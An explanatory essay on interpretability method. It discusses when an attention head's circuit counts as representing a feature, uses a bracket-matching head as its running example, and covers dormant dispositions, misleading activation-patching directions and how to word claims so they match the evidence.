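The head's output, unlike its weights, changes with the text. Suppose it shows only which bracket came last, and that 100 positions in a text divide up like this (the numbers are invented):

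| | Latest bracket is "(" | Latest bracket is ")" |
|---|---|---|
| A bracket is open | 40 | 10 |
| No bracket is open | 0 | 50 |

Before we see the output, our uncertainty about whether a bracket is open is 1 bit. If the latest bracket is "(", no uncertainty remains. If it is ")", as it is at 60% of the positions, the chance of an open bracket is one in six, which leaves 0.65 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.39 bits, so the output carries 0.61 bits of information about whether a bracket is open. Harding would test for such information in a real model by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations, and checking it on new inputs.

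The use criterion requires an intervention in which researchers reduce the information about open brackets in the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model does worse. Such an intervention is difficult because we don't know how later layers decode the information. Harding therefore requires that it make every successful and plausible probe less certain. Nobody has run this test on B5H0.

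The misrepresentation criterion raises a different problem. In the ten nested positions, the output is what it would be if no bracket were open. This is an error if the output represents whether a bracket is open, but if it represents which bracket came last, it is correct every time. The OV entries are the same under both descriptions, so we can't choose between them without knowing what the output is for. This is why Harding's criteria are relative to a task. If the task is to close brackets, the ten cases are errors.

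*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives a clearer example, a small network whose task is to recognise when things are the same. One of its variables can track whether two faces show the same expression. The network uses this variable to produce its answer, and when the variable is wrong, that helps explain why the answer is wrong. The task is known in advance, so it is clear what counts as an error.

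### Representation without misrepresentation

Harding calls the three criteria building blocks rather than a strict definition, and not everyone accepts them all. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

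Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because errors alone don't explain failure. A map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else still works for a driver who uses only highways. Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task. A map of the city should help explain any trip across it, not just the one we are studying.

Yetman counts behaviour as robust if it survives small changes in circumstances, including changes to circumstances the system never encounters. This counts against saying that B5H0 represents open brackets, since adding one nested pair would mislead it. Saying that it represents the latest bracket fits better, but that claim would still need evidence that the model relies on the head's output.

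### A disposition that is seldom exercised

One could defend the weaker claim that B5H0's OV circuit is disposed to promote ")" when it receives "(". A disposition can be real even if nothing triggers it. In *Position*, a paper on evidence in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same. Only a magnet reveals the difference, which exists even when no magnet is present.

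Unfamiliar inputs can trigger a head's dispositions, as lists of repeated names did for head 8.11 of GPT-2 small. Removing other heads can also trigger them, as it does for the backup name movers. A list of such dispositions is useful to someone who wants to know what a model might do in an unusual situation, even if ordinary text triggers few of them.

But dispositions in this sense are very common. Every column of an OV table has ten largest entries, whatever the head does. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and about 50,000 tokens, so its OV tables contain about 72 million of these entries. If each one counts as something the model knows, "knows" no longer distinguishes anything. Yetman notes that a map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed. The map doesn't represent the ink, because no one's behaviour towards ink depends on the map.

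Wen and colleagues make this problem worse by proving that any transformer can be approximated by deleting weights from a larger random one. A large enough random network therefore contains the parts of an excellent bracket parser, but few people would say that it knows how to match brackets.

Unused structure can also be an accident, like the interference weights that changed when Olah and colleagues retrained a network from a different random start. If several models retrained this way each had a head with B5H0's pattern of bracket entries, the pattern would be unlikely to be an accident. An accident is already less likely for B5H0 than for a head that never attends to brackets, because training could have shaped B5H0's bracket entries.

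A disposition that some text can trigger is more interesting than one that only a researcher's intervention can trigger. Intervention experiments don't always distinguish between the two.

### Patching through dormant directions

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one input but replace part of its activations with those from another input, to test whether that part carries the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that when researchers replace only one direction in the activations, the output can change as expected even if that direction doesn't carry the information.

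A simple example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first also contains x, but it is disconnected because its output weight is 0. The second is dormant because its value is always 0, although changing that value would change the output.

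Suppose that we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run on 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run on 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Run on 1, patched from 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patch works perfectly without changing the unit that carries the signal. The difference between the two inputs comes from the disconnected unit. The patch transfers half of that difference to the dormant unit, which changes the output through a route the network never uses without the patch.

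Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched for a direction that signals to the name movers which name to avoid, based on the order of the names. They searched both an MLP layer that seems to contribute little to the task and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means no preference on average.

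| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activity that the layer's output weights don't pass on, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the direction still worked without the part that the name movers' queries can't read. With random weights in the MLP layer, another direction had an even stronger effect, and the layer can't have learned that direction.

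Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think such directions reflect how networks store information, and that convincing examples would reveal latent causal structure. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference by nearly half matters even if it seldom changes the answer.

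Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects genuine directions. In the small network, they take the direction of the third unit, which carries the signal, and remove the part that has no effect on the output. Patching along what remains gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Rescaling it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, gives 5 again. The misleading direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it, so neither version of the test identifies the genuine direction in this network. The better evidence in GPT-2 comes from patching the whole layer and from the random weights.

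Another possible explanation is that the MLP layer contains two meaningful signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues can't fully rule this out, but they find it unlikely because the same argument would apply to almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate.

The same caution applies when researchers force a head to attend to a particular token. If we made B5H0 attend to "(" in the middle of a word and the model then predicted ")", that would confirm the OV entry but wouldn't show that the model closes brackets this way, because we supplied the attention. Makelov and colleagues recommend checking what a direction does in the unmodified model as well as its effect on the output. For a head, this means recording how much attention it gives to the source token on ordinary text.

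### How to word the claim

Joshi and colleagues propose matching the wording of a claim to the type of evidence for it, using a scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At the lowest level, researchers observe that two things occur together. At the next, they change one and measure the effect on the other. At the highest, they say what would have happened on a particular input if something had been different. In their example, a model refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is "decodable" there, but not that the model represents it there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can say that the change has this effect under the conditions tested, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal.

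An OV entry is hard to place on this scale because it gives the result of an intervention, but only for the head's output. If we fixed the head's attention and input, it would write a certain vector. What the model would then do depends on everything that comes later. From an OV result, we can therefore say that a head "would write" a vector, but we need a record of attention to say "writes" and an ablation or a similar test to say "uses".

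"Encodes" is easier to misread because people apply it to both weights and activations. Mechanistic Validity's page on OV and QK circuits says a head "structurally encodes" copying if its strongest OV direction lines up with the relevant tokens. The qualifier helps, but a reader could easily miss it and assume that the head copies those tokens in practice. "Its OV circuit maps each name to itself" gives the same information without that risk.

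The same site recommends stating a claim's strongest and weakest evidence, its scope, and the next experiment that would strengthen it. For the bracket head, this might read:

*In one small character-level model, the OV circuit of head B5H0 raises the logit of ")" when it receives "(". On a few hand-written prompts, the head attended to the latest bracket, whether or not it was still open. It is not known whether this affects the model's predictions. Ablating the head on unseen text, with separate results for nested and unnested brackets, would test this.*
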